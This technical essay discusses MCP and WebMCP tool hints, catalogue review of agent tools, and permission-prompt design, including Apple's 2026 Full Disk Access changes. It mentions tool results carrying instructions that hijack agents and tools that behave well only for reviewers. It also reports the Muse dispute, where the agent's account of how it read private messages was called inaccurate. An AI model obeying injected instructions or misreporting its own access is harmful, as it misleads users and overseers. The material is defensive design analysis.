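WebMCP has its own set of hints, and Chrome for Developers recommends three. `readOnlyHint` does the same job as in MCP. `untrustedContentHint` marks tools whose results include text from outsiders, such as product reviews, which might contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. `consequentialHint` marks high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm. It suits `share_folder` much better than the MCP hints do.

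To set `destructiveHint`, the developer has to decide whether the tool deletes anything. Sharing a folder, buying a flight and calling `finalizeCart` when it makes a purchase don't delete anything, but all three could be high-stakes or hard to reverse, which is what the developer has to judge for this label.

The drawback is that the hint is vague. Two developers who agree on every fact about a tool can disagree about whether it is "significant", and a shop that loses sales to confirmation prompts has a reason to decide that a small purchase isn't. The hint also combines how significant an action is with whether it can be undone, which a user might want to know separately. For example, an agent might be able to reverse a large transfer but not recall a trivial email.

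WebMCP's `untrustedContentHint` is clearer than MCP's `openWorldHint` because it is narrower. `openWorldHint` covers both a tool that reads strangers' web pages and one that sends private files to strangers. The first puts the agent at risk of manipulation and the second leaks data, so a client's developers might want it to respond differently to each. `untrustedContentHint` covers only reading, and none of the three hints that Chrome recommends is specifically for sending.

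### Labels that nobody can trust

A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. MCP's designers saw this from the start and argued about whether the labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they would do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

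They settled on a compromise in which every annotation is a hint, clients must treat hints as untrusted by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on the information it has about the server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its official C# software, comes closer to Hosmer's position. It tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server.

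A slightly softer rule could reasonably let hints from an unknown developer add a warning but never remove one. A dishonest developer gains by claiming that a tool is harmless, but has little reason to claim falsely that it is dangerous. The softer rule would make almost no difference in MCP, because a client that ignores the hints and applies the defaults already assumes the worst. It makes more sense for `consequentialHint`, where a value of `true` from an unknown shop gives the browser a reason to ask the user for confirmation when it otherwise might not have.

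The compromise also depends on clients being able to identify trustworthy servers, and most do little to check. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients take the installation of a server as a sign that the user trusts it. So when a user adds a server after reading its description, the client relies on labels written by the same developer who wrote that description.

Even a trustworthy developer can describe or label a tool incorrectly. Most of the mismatches between description and code in the previous studies could have come from honest developers, and someone who forgets to mention an upload in the description will probably also forget it when setting the labels. A company's own internal server deserves more trust than a stranger's, but its read-only labels still need checking.

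To test what a label can reasonably do, Model Context Protocol distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. If a label is useful only when it is true, the developer should enforce the behavior it describes elsewhere, for example through the credential or the system that runs the code.

`readOnlyHint` is an awkward case by that test, because its main use is to let a client skip the confirmation, which is safe only if the label is true. In 2005, Google's Web Accelerator deleted people's pages because it relied on a similar promise, that following a link changed nothing. A developer can make the hint more reliable by giving a read-only tool a credential that can't write. If the tool's code then tries to change a file, the service blocks it, regardless of the label. This keeps the tool from changing anything in that account, though the tool could still leak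 what it reads.

### Proposals for richer labels

Several people have proposed additions to the four hints through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), the process for changing MCP. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) described two possible additions. `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, such as by email or upload. It would not cover the separate risk of reading text from strangers. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

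Both would help with `share_folder`, though the second would have to cover two effects with a single yes or no. The user can withdraw the group's access but can't recall the email, so the accurate answer would be "no", the same as for a tool that wipes a disk.

SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, is more ambitious because it labels a tool's results as well as the tool itself. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it to fill gaps they had found when running MCP in production. If an agent opens a payslip and the server marks the result as sensitive, the client treats the whole session as sensitive, and nothing the agent does afterwards can lower that level. If the agent then tries to call `share_folder`, the client has a reason to stop and ask, even though the tool's own labels haven't changed. The labels would also keep a growing record of where the data came from.

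Experimental code would let servers declare still more. kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* lists the kind of data involved (such as health or financial records), where inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome is. Those labels would show whether the files stay internal or go outside, and something about how much that matters, but apparently not that 60 people are about to read them.

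SEP-1984 proposes a comprehensive set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft because he couldn't see how a client would behave differently if it had them. The Model Context Protocol project has since made that the first question it asks about any new annotation. The question is a good way to keep the protocol small, but it can undervalue annotations that only inform the user. Showing a user "This emails twelve people" is useful even if it doesn't change what the software does, because it may change what the user decides.

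Neither proposal has become part of MCP. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists both as drafts. It also sets up the Tool Annotations Interest Group, which Morrow and Reichel lead, with members from Microsoft, Cloudflare and elsewhere. The group can recommend changes but cannot make them, and the charter still lists its meeting frequency as "TBD". One of the group's open questions is whether MCP needs a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary that developers can extend.

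The group is also considering SEP-1862, which would let a client ask for the labels that apply to a particular call. Currently, a tool that can either list or delete files must carry the deletion label even when it is only listing them. Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* discussion links the idea to SEP-1913, so that a client could see the richer labels before the tool runs.

Future revisions of MCP may not include any of these proposals. In the meantime, a developer who wants to publish more than the four hints can put the effect list under `_meta` in machine-readable form. Few clients will use it at first, but a reviewer who knows where to look could compare the list with the code. Model Context Protocol also recommends this route for testing an idea before proposing it.

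## Reviewing and presenting tools in a catalogue

Developers write the descriptions and labels that explain what their own tools do. A catalogue lets someone else check these once, on behalf of everyone who later connects the tool. It also lets people read about a tool before they sign in or grant access.

### What an entry should contain

A person choosing from a catalogue needs to know who publishes the server, what each tool changes or sends, where their data goes, which credentials the server needs, and which version the entry describes. They also need to know who checked each claim. Suppose a made-up company called Harbour offers `share_folder` from its own remote server. A good entry might look like this:

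| Item | What the entry tells the user | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Harbour Ltd, harbour.example | The catalogue confirmed that Harbour controls the domain |
| Effects | Lets a person or group read a folder and everything in it, including files added later; Google emails them | A reviewer ran the tool on a test account on 3 November |
| Data | Harbour receives the folder's ID and the email address, and passes both to Google | Nobody; this is Harbour's statement |
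| Credentials | A Google sign-in that covers the user's whole Drive | The reviewer read this on Google's consent page |
| Version | 1.4, published on 1 November | The catalogue recorded it |
| Unknown | Automations that react when someone shares a folder | Nobody; the user's administrator can check |

A single "verified" badge would hide the differences between these rows. The people who run the catalogue know who Harbour is, and their reviewer has seen the email go out, but they have only Harbour's statement about what the server does with the address. Someone sharing recipes may not care about that, but a lawyer sharing a client's papers might decide not to connect.

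The credentials row should list all the access the user will grant, which can be more than the tools need. Anthropic explains that Claude requests the scopes a connector advertises. If the connector advertises none, Claude requests the scopes that the service's authorization server publishes, which may be broader.

A server with 40 tools also needs a summary, since few people will read all the descriptions. A summary such as "Three tools email other people, one deletes files, and 36 only read data" would let a user go straight to the four that matter most.

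### Listing, identity checks and behavioural review

The operators of a catalogue can list a server without knowing who runs it. Even if they do know, they may not have tested any of its tools. Users can easily mistake a listing for evidence of testing.

The official MCP Registry mostly lists servers and checks names. It describes its moderation as "quite permissive" and removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Its terms (MCP Registry, 2025) offer no guarantee of accuracy, completeness or safety. Publishers must prove that they control the name they use. According to a guide from Vaquill, they do this by logging in to GitHub if the name is based on a GitHub account, or by adding a DNS record or a file on a website if it is based on a company's domain. Vaquill searched the registry for "legal" on 12 October 2026 and got an unvetted list of 65 servers.

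As QVeris explains, a registry entry records where the server is, how to start or reach it and which keys it needs. It doesn't normally describe the tools, and the client gets their schemas from the running server. A reader can therefore learn that a server needs an API key but not what the server will do with it. Developers could partly fill this gap with custom metadata. MCP Registry accepts up to 4,096 bytes of it with each version, which is enough for the effect list of `share_folder`. Nobody can alter a version's metadata after publication, so readers would have a fixed record of what the developer claimed about that version.

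OpenAI does more to establish who the publisher is. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* requires publishers to verify their identity as a person or business, and OpenAI rejects submissions under an unverified name. *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires publishers to verify the server's domain by posting a code from OpenAI on it. The publisher also provides a test account, five tasks that the plugin should complete, three that it should not, and a video. OpenAI says it "may" conduct automated scans or manual reviews, which doesn't commit it to having a person run every tool.

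OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* contain the clearest rule on side effects in any of the three catalogues. Every tool description must explain what the tool does, when to use it, and "any relevant limitations or side effects", and OpenAI may reject a plugin if a description leaves the tool's behaviour unclear. The guidelines also ban general-purpose tools that let a model find and run operations OpenAI hasn't reviewed individually. Without that ban, a developer could submit one harmless-looking tool called `run_action` and use it to give the model access to unreviewed tools.

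Anthropic's directory policy (Anthropic, 2026) requires descriptions to "precisely match actual functionality" but doesn't mention side effects by name. A strict reviewer could still reject the description "Delete an event" for a tool that also sends cancellation notices, since the policy also forbids unexpected functionality.

A connector's label shows how much checking it has had. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then select listings for "Verified" review if they seem highly useful, and reviewers run a functional test of each tool. According to Anthropic, reviewers ask for test access only at that stage, so a Community connector that requires a login can appear in the directory before any reviewer has used it. Claude shows users a reminder before they connect a Community connector.

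| | OpenAI | Anthropic | MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified person or business, plus a domain check | Contact details, but no proof of domain ownership | Control of the published name |
| Tool descriptions | Must disclose side effects | Must match what the tool does | Not part of the standard entry |
| Behaviour | Possible scans or manual review, with test cases from the developer | Automatic scan for all; functional test of each tool for Verified | No code scan |

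An identity check can also go out of date. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined 67,057 servers collected from six other catalogues, four of which only link to code hosted elsewhere, such as on GitHub. If a developer deletes or renames their account, an attacker may be able to claim the old name, and the catalogue's link then leads to the attacker's code. A catalogue should therefore check ownership at publication and periodically afterwards. Li and Gao also found that setup examples on one catalogue, mcp.so, could expose the server owners' access tokens.

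Neither company accepts tools that transfer money, so the order tool with the missing confirmation prompt would probably be ineligible for either directory, however well its developer described it. But someone with the server's address can still add the tool to Claude as a "Custom" connector, which Anthropic hasn't reviewed.

Anthropic also rejects any tool that can send both GET requests and requests meant to change something, such as POST. The developer has to split the tool, even if its description explains the difference. This makes it much easier for a user to allow reading alone. But the rule sorts requests by their declared method, so it wouldn't catch a service that deletes something in response to a GET request, as some sites did in 2005.

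### The same hint can need different values

The directories also define MCP's hints in their own ways. Under MCP's definition, `destructiveHint` should be false for `share_folder`, because sharing only adds access. OpenAI says the hint should be true if a tool can send messages that the user can't take back, even by default or as an indirect side effect, which covers Drive's notification email. Anthropic requires it to be true for tools that "modify or delete data", which also seems to include sharing.

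A developer who wants `share_folder` listed in either directory should therefore set the hint to true. This also suits the user, because Claude always asks for confirmation before running a destructive tool but can run read-only tools without asking. However, the server will then also give other clients a value that would be wrong under MCP's own guidance. The description has to make clear that the danger is exposure rather than deletion.

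OpenAI is strict about `readOnlyHint` too. Under its review requirements, writing a log counts as a change, so the weather tool that saves each city in a usage history couldn't be labelled read-only.

The requirements keep changing. OpenAI's *Plugins*, an earlier copy of the guidelines, required developers to justify each hint in detail and to make clear in the tool definition if a tool sends data elsewhere. The current guidelines no longer require justifications, although OpenAI's page on server reviews still refers to them. They also omit the separate sentence about sending data, though they still count uploads and emails as writes. Dropping the justifications looks like a loss, even if it speeds up submissions, because writing them made developers think about side effects and gave reviewers something specific to test.

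### A review procedure

A reviewer can check a tool in five steps. Developers can follow the same steps before submitting one, and an organisation can follow them before letting its staff use a server.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the text with the code | Uploads, file changes and false promises in the developer's own code | Effects inside outside services, and any difference between the published code and the code that runs |
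| Run the tool in a test account | Emails, changed permissions and unexpected connections | Effects that appear later or with other inputs |
| Vary the inputs | Effects that depend on defaults, groups or repeated calls | A server that recognises the reviewer and behaves well |
| Check the hints | Labels that contradict what happened in the tests | Effects that no hint covers |
| Mark what remains hidden | Blanks that users would read as "no effect" | The hidden effects themselves |

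**Comparing the text with the code.** The reviewer follows each tool's function through the code and writes down its effects before reading the description, so that the developer's wording doesn't influence what they notice. A language model can do a first pass if the reviewer asks it to look for mismatches rather than confirm that everything matches. A submission guide for coding agents on skills.sh describes a pass in which the agent reads each tool and the functions it calls, compares them with the name, description and hints, and asks the developer before changing anything.

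This step depends on the reviewer having the code that will actually run. A reviewer can read the same program the user will run if the server is local, but the developer of a remote server may supply source code that differs from the version on the server, by accident or on purpose. OpenAI stores the tool definitions it scans but keeps no copy of the server's code.

To test a local server, the reviewer starts it in an isolated environment filled with invented files. They record the files and their permissions, call the tool once while logging every outgoing connection, and then compare the files and permissions with the earlier record. This would have exposed both the file search that opened a folder to every user and the PDF converter that sent documents to an outside company. Encryption usually hides the content of a connection, so the log may show only the recipient. To check the content,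 the reviewer can route the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it and search for an unusual name planted in the test document.

For an account-based tool such as `share_folder`, the reviewer can repeat the developer's test with two accounts and check both the folder's permissions and the recipient's inbox.

Each of OpenAI's five positive test cases gives a prompt, the tools it should trigger and the expected result, so a tool can pass regardless of its side effects. The developer also chooses the cases, so a reviewer looking for side effects has to write more.

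**Varying the inputs.** One successful call to `share_folder` reveals little about the others. The recipient may be a person or a group, and inside or outside the company. The ID may belong to a folder or a single file. The notification setting may be off or left at its default. Testing every combination takes

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 calls

If the reviewer repeats each call once to see whether a retry sends a second email, the total is 32 calls. A reviewer with less time should start with the settings that the developer left out of the code.

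Reviewers will still miss some effects. A dishonest developer could make the server behave well for accounts that look like a reviewer's, or wait a month before starting to collect data. Researchers have found similar problems in phone apps. Shi and colleagues cite InconPreter, a system that focuses on privacy leaks that occur only when an app's interface is in a particular state.

**Checking the hints.** The reviewer sets each hint from the test results, using the catalogue's definitions, and only then looks at the developer's values. OpenAI enforces its rules on hints in at least some cases. A developer's post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a notice saying that one or more of the developer's hints didn't appear to match the tool's behaviour. Anthropic says missing annotations are the top reason for rejection, accounting for 30% of cases. That figure covers hints that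 developers left out, which a program can find in seconds. It doesn't show how often reviewers catch false hints.

When a tool sends a request to a server that the reviewer can't inspect, the reviewer can still record who receives it and what it contains, and ask the developer what happens next. The entry should present the answer as the developer's statement. The earlier steps still help with remote services. For example, a reviewer can't read the calendar service's code, but if they invite a second test account to an event and then delete the event, they will find the cancellation notice in that account's inbox. The entry should state that the reviewer couldn't check what the service does with its own records of the meeting.

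### What catalogues could require

Shi and colleagues want registries and marketplaces to publish a tool only if its description matches its code. They propose four measures, which existing catalogues have only partly adopted.

The first is evidence at publication, such as a report comparing each tool's description with its code, especially for tools that can do a lot of damage. A developer could produce much of this with the procedure above. Anthropic currently has developers confirm that they have run every tool, but their confirmation isn't evidence that they did. A log of the calls and the resulting changes would take little extra work, and a reviewer could repeat the calls to check it.

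Shi and colleagues also want catalogues to display consistency labels, side effects and the status of any checks. Anthropic already collects some of this information by having developers state whether a connector reads data, writes it or both, whether the service behind it is their own or someone else's, and whether it handles health data. But it collects these answers in separate steps from the one it describes as the public-facing listing, which consists of the name, descriptions, links, categories and icon. Publishing the answers, marked as the developer's own, would take very little work.

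Another proposal is to reject tools whose descriptions clearly don't match their behaviour, make unsupported claims or omit consequential side effects. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules already allow them to do most of this. How often they test for these problems matters more, but neither company publishes a figure.

Shi and colleagues recommend structured metadata for side effects, together with minimum standards for descriptions. A catalogue could then let users filter out every tool that emails other people, which can't be done reliably with free text. Developers could still make false entries, but a false "sends messages: no" is much easier to test, and to hold against the developer, than a vague sentence.

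### Cost, delay and false assurance

Checking every tool by hand would take a very long time. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,907 tools that Shi and colleagues' detector flagged would take one reviewer about 477 hours, or twelve working weeks. Testing each of the 17,030 tools with descriptions for an hour would take one full-time reviewer more than eight years, and most of the tools would have changed by then.

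A catalogue could reasonably run an automatic comparison on every tool and reserve hands-on testing for tools that send, spend or delete things, or change who can see them. Anthropic instead selects listings for closer review partly by how useful they seem. That protects the largest number of users, but an obscure tool that can erase a database may never get that review. A rule based on possible harm would be a good addition.

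Reviews also delay honest developers, including those trying to fix a poor description. OpenAI gives no estimate of how long a review takes and doesn't accept requests to speed one up. When a developer corrects the description of a published tool, the old text stays in use until the new one passes an automated check. The delay is usually worth accepting, because it also applies to changes that make a description worse.

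A badge can do harm if users think it means more than it does. If a catalogue gave a "consistent" badge to every tool that passed the detector, about one badge in forty would be wrong, judging by Shi and colleagues' hand-checked sample. That estimate includes only mismatches with the tool's own code, so the calendar tool could still get the badge.

A badge's meaning can also change while its appearance stays the same. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* stated that Anthropic had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". The current version refers to "quality and compatibility" and adds that verification "isn't a security audit". The new wording is more accurate, but the checkmark beside the connector's name is the same, so a user who saw only the checkmark wouldn't know that anything had changed.

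Some catalogues of agent skills present safety results in confusing ways. ClawHub's *mcp-registry* describes a skill as appearing safe while the results of one of its malware checks are still pending. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-verifier* (2026) gives a skill a "SAFE" rating alongside a flag that reads "CREDENTIALS_UNSAFE", and a user who read only these two labels would not know which to believe. According to the full analysis, the skill's script asks for an API key, handles it locally and sends it only to the address the user chooses.

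A sentence such as "We ran all six tools on 3 November and did not read the code" would be better than either label. It fits on one line and shows users what the reviewers did and did not check.

### Evidence from app stores

Researchers began comparing app descriptions with app behaviour long before MCP existed. Pandita, Xiao and colleagues (2013), in *WHYPER*, looked for sentences in Android app descriptions that explain why an app needs a permission. A sentence about emailing a photo to friends, for example, gives a reason to read the address book without mentioning "contacts". Their program analysed the grammar of each sentence and compared it with terms from Android's programming documentation. They tested it on 581 apps and three permissions covering the address book, calendar and microphone. On average, 82.8% of the sentences it picked out did explain the permission, and it found 81.5%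 of all the sentences that did.

An app can explain why it needs a permission and still use that permission for something it doesn't disclose. An app that emails photos to friends has a good reason to read the address book, but it could also upload the whole address book to an advertiser. WHYPER would not flag the description, because it compared the text with the permission rather than with what the app did.

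*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) came closer to examining what apps do. It introduced CHABADA, a program that sorted more than 22,500 Android apps into groups with similar descriptions, then looked for apps that used sensitive functions others in their group didn't. A weather app that sent text messages would stand out from other weather apps. In a test, CHABADA flagged 56% of the malicious apps without being given any examples of malware.

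A catalogue could compare tools that do the same job, since it may have dozens for each common one. If one weather tool contacts an analytics service and the others don't, a reviewer can check that tool first. But this comparison would miss undisclosed behaviour that is common. If every calendar tool notifies guests without disclosing it, none of them will stand out, and they will all surprise users.

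Apple and Google later had developers declare what data their apps collect. These privacy labels are the closest parallel to MCP's hints, because the developer fills them in and the store displays them. *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,687 iPhone apps from the German App Store. They planted 18 pieces of invented data on the test phones, opened each app without touching anything in it, and recorded its traffic. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true share was probably higher, because many apps send more once somebody starts using them.

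Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the data safety labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. The sample was small, and the study compared two statements by the same developer rather than testing what the apps did. Both audits date from the labels' early years, so they don't show how accurate the labels are now.

The main lesson also applies to tool catalogues. A label that a developer fills in and nobody tests will often be wrong, even in a store run by a large company with a review process. Koch and colleagues' method also suits local servers well, and a catalogue could automate most of it.

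Remote servers are harder to check than phone apps. In the app studies, researchers could install each app on a phone they controlled and record everything it sent. They can record a request to Harbour's server, but not what that server sends on to others. Phones also enforce permissions, so an app without access to the address book can't normally read it. The nearest equivalent for a remote tool is the scope of the user's credential, which is a good reason for a catalogue to list that scope prominently.

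The reader has also changed from a person to an agent. Shi and colleagues point out that app descriptions were written for people, who can sometimes make up for a poor one with experience and common sense. Someone who sees a torch app asking for their contacts, for example, may decide against it. When an agent reads the description, a mistake in the text can directly cause a wrong call. However, a model will read every description it receives, so an accurate warning is more likely to be noticed.

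But that warning has to reach the model. The client gets its tool definitions from the server, so the model won't see a reviewer's findings on a catalogue page unless the client passes them on. The user may not see the page either, because Claude can recommend any connector in Anthropic's directory during a conversation, and the user can then connect it without browsing the catalogue. A client that makes such recommendations should show the tool's global effects in the recommendation and give the model the same information before it chooses what to suggest.

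## Designing the prompt that asks for access

Users who never open a catalogue will usually still see a prompt before an agent gets access to a tool. The client's developer writes it from whatever the server has disclosed, and has room for a few sentences and two or three buttons.

### Two prompts for `share_folder`

Suppose a user asks an assistant to share an album of holiday photos with the family, and the assistant needs `share_folder`, the tool from the invented company Harbour. A poor prompt might look like this:

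> **Connect Harbour to Google Drive?**
>
> Harbour would like to manage your files so that your assistant can do more for you.
>
> [Allow] [Maybe later]

A better one would be:

> **Let your assistant share Drive folders with other people?**
>
> People you share with can read the files in the folder, including any you add later. If you share with a group, so can anyone who joins it. Google emails them. You can stop sharing at any time, but you can't take back the email or any copies.
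>
> Your assistant can share only the folders you choose. Harbour, which runs this tool, gets access to your whole Drive and could change or delete any file.
>
> If you say no, you can still share folders yourself in Drive.
>
> [Choose folders] [Don't allow]

The better prompt opens with a bold line about how the tool will change other people's access, because a hurried user may read only that line. The poor prompt opens with the name of a company the user may never have heard of. Its phrase "manage your files" could mean anything from sorting files to deleting them, and "do more for you" is advertising that doesn't describe what the tool does.

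The prompt describes sharing by saying what people will be able to do. "People you share with can read the files" is easier to picture than "modifies folder permissions", though both describe the same change. The prompt leaves out limited-access subfolders, which stay closed, because a user who doesn't know about them will overestimate how much is being shared. A link to the full description can cover them.

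The prompt doesn't include the number of files or readers, because the grant covers calls the agent hasn't made yet. A preview of a single call can include those numbers.

The prompt includes the paragraph about Harbour because "Choose folders" restricts only the assistant. The client can enforce the user's choice by checking the folder ID in each call and blocking calls to folders the user didn't pick. But Harbour holds a Google credential for the whole Drive, which the client can't narrow. Without the second sentence of that paragraph, a user who picked one folder could reasonably believe that Harbour had access only to that folder.

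"Maybe later" postpones the decision, so a user who clicks it can expect to see the prompt again. "Don't allow" refuses access, and the line above it describes what the user loses by choosing it.

### When to ask

The client could ask for access to every tool when the user connects Harbour, or wait until a task needs one. Waiting usually works better, because the user can compare the prompt with what they have just asked for. A sharing prompt will make sense to someone who asked the assistant to share photos, but someone who asked for a summary of a report will suspect that something is wrong.

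A prompt that appears only when the agent needs access interrupts a task the user wants to finish, and people often click through dialogs that interrupt them. Waiting to ask also doesn't work if the user is about to leave the agent running overnight, so the client has to ask before they go.

macOS handles two of its permissions in opposite ways, as the Mac developer Michael Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, points out. When an app wants the user's contacts, macOS shows a standard dialog that includes the app's reason for asking. Full Disk Access opens nearly everything on the Mac, yet an app has no way to request it. The app has to show its own instructions for finding the right page in System Settings. The user therefore makes the more serious decision further away from the task that led to it.

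### How much one grant covers

A grant's breadth depends on which tools it includes, which files or accounts they can touch, how long it lasts, and whether the agent must ask again before each call. The poor prompt for `share_folder` asks for the broadest option in all four respects without mentioning any of them.

*AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) describes the Windows setup for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Users choose from three bundles of permissions. "Read-only" lets the agent see the screen and information about the device. "Standard" also lets it run commands, edit files, and convert between speech and text. "Full access" adds the camera, location, and browser control. Users can then adjust each capability, for example by always allowing location but requiring the agent to ask before each screen capture.

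Bundling permissions saves time, but a bundle's name can hide what it allows. "Standard" sounds like the ordinary choice, so someone who wants only dictation may pick it and also let the agent run commands. "Read-only" sounds harmless, but it can let the agent see a bank balance or a private conversation on the screen. A short list of the most powerful permissions beside each name would help more than a better name.

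The prompt should ask for permission to read and permission to act separately. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages app that can read, summarise, draft and send messages. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, users can approve each message or have ChatGPT send them automatically. Someone who only wants summaries of a family chat doesn't need to let the agent send messages to it.

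The plugin also has a global effect before it sends anything, because it can read what other people have written to the user. Walsh, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026), contrasts this with taking a screenshot of a chat, which may break a friend's trust but, in Walsh's view, doesn't let a third party into the conversation. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thinks "spyware" is a little too strong a word, since the feature is off by default and the user has to grant access explicitly. Still, this requires only the user's consent. A prompt can't obtain the friend's, but it can include the line "ChatGPT will be able to read what other people have written to you", so that the user at least considers them.

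### What refusal costs

A user who refuses a grant should lose only the feature that needs it. If the user refuses `share_folder`, the assistant can still find the photo album and open Drive's own sharing window. If refusing made the assistant stop working altogether, the user would be deciding whether to keep the assistant, and their approval would be poor evidence that they accept the sharing.

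The client should also record a refusal. It can show the prompt again when the user next requests something that needs the tool, but showing it every day until the user gives in pressures them to grant access.

### The dispute over Muse

A September 2026 dispute over Full Disk Access shows how badly a grant can go wrong even when it takes several steps. The permission covers data belonging to other apps, including Mail, Messages and Safari. Apple cites backup software as a reason for having it. But according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, the desktop apps of AI agents such as OpenClaw and Meta's Muse often encourage users to grant it.

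NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* covers both Meta's response and a report by Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., that Muse had accessed his private messages although Full Disk Access was off. When Aten asked Muse how it got the messages, it replied that it was syncing notifications from his device. He suspected that the agent was receiving previews of incoming messages through those notifications, which would have bypassed the permission.

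Meta rejected this. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said the Messages connection was optional and worked only if the user turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's own Messages connector. David Singleton, another Meta executive, described several permission steps and said even a bug in the app couldn't bypass them. He also said Muse's explanation about notifications was inaccurate. Jeff Johnson, in a post that Tsai quotes, sided with Meta and thought Aten had granted the access himself. NDTV Profit considered what happened on the device unresolved.

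If Aten was right, the permission failed, and no wording could have helped him. Meta's version is more worrying for prompt designers. If it was right, a technology columnist went through several permission steps and still believed he had refused, which means adding steps doesn't guarantee understanding.

Aten also had no good way to check. He asked the agent, but according to Meta, its answer was false. Tsai similarly faults Full Disk Access because users can't see what an app has done with it.

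### Apple's warning and the new screen

On 2 October 2026, Apple warned in a note about Full Disk Access that some developers were exposing files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". It promised controls that would require "very explicit user action". Apple cited the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason but did not name Meta or Muse. It added that access to communication apps can also compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with.

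The controls arrived on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3, with another developer note. Apple wrote that users should understand that such access "puts all of the data on their Mac at risk", and that the changes were "designed to help them do that". When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders they select (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). To give the app access to everything, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections". A second screen then lists what the app could do, with a red "OK" button beside each item. The user must click every "OK" before the button that turns on access will work, and must then enter a password.

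Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes the warning at the top of that screen, "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from", followed by the app's name. The consequences it lists are that the app can

- read, change, delete and export all the user's data,
- view hidden and recently deleted photos, and
- see the browsing history and browse as the user.

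The last item includes bank and medical accounts, according to Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*.

These three items are much better than the name "Full Disk Access", which describes a part of the computer and leaves users to work out what it holds. "Recently deleted photos" is a particularly good choice, since many people would assume those photos were gone. But all three items concern the user's own data. Apple's October note also mentioned the people users communicate with, and its support page *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* adds that an app can reach data from other user accounts on the same Mac. Someone who shares a computer with a partner would want to see that warning on the screen itself.

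Apple has split up a second permission. In macOS 27.2, one setting let an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. In 27.3, assistive technologies have their own setting, and other apps that control the Mac need one called "System & App Protection Override". Under the override, the user can let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, or have it ask each time.

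In the November note, Apple also tells developers to make sure that an app still works if the user grants access to only some folders. Backup and assistive apps can apply for an exemption that keeps the old approval process for new installations.

Apple released a third test version to developers on 30 November, according to TuttoTech's *Sono disponibili le Beta 3 “per lo sviluppo” di iOS 27.3* (2026), which predicted the finished release by mid-December. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that this version removed settings that had let testers switch off some of the new protections. It also made the list easier to use by having the "+" button show apps that recently asked for access.

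### What the Apple case leaves unsolved

The new screen appears only for new requests, and apps keep any access they already have. If Meta's account of the dispute is right, a user in Aten's position would keep sharing his messages without seeing the warning. Apple could have shown the screen once for each existing grant, but that would have annoyed everyone who uses a backup program.

Choosing folders is also harder than it needs to be. Tsai complains that an app still can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has chosen. His mail filter, SpamSieve, needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history. The new controls suit it in principle, but he has to write instructions for users to find the right folders themselves in System Settings. A client that offers `share_folder` can do better by opening the folder list at the holiday photos the user has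 just mentioned.

Heer thinks the second screen makes apps look like malware, and compares the red buttons to initialling each paragraph of a legal document. His criticism is reasonable, because the warning describes what an app could do, which is the same for a respected search tool and a program written to steal data. Apple has few alternatives, since it can't predict what an app will do with access to the whole disk. The developer of a tool prompt has more information, because each tool has its own description. The better `share_folder` prompt can therefore state what the tool does and, separately, what Harbour's credential would allow.

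The wording also doesn't show that anyone understands it. Apple stated what the screen was designed to achieve, which is different from measuring whether it did. Three clicks on "OK" don't show that the user understood the screen, and neither does a password, which only confirms who was at the keyboard.

### When extra friction is justified

Permission prompts can add friction without giving the user new information. TidBITS's *macOS 15 Sequoia’s Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security* (2024) describes an earlier test version of macOS that asked users every week, and again after every restart or login, whether a screenshot app could keep recording the screen. The button that opened System Settings had the same effect as the one that allowed the recording, and the settings page explained nothing further. The reviewer thought the prompts made people less alert to security, which fits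 researchers' findings about Android users who had stopped reading permissions.

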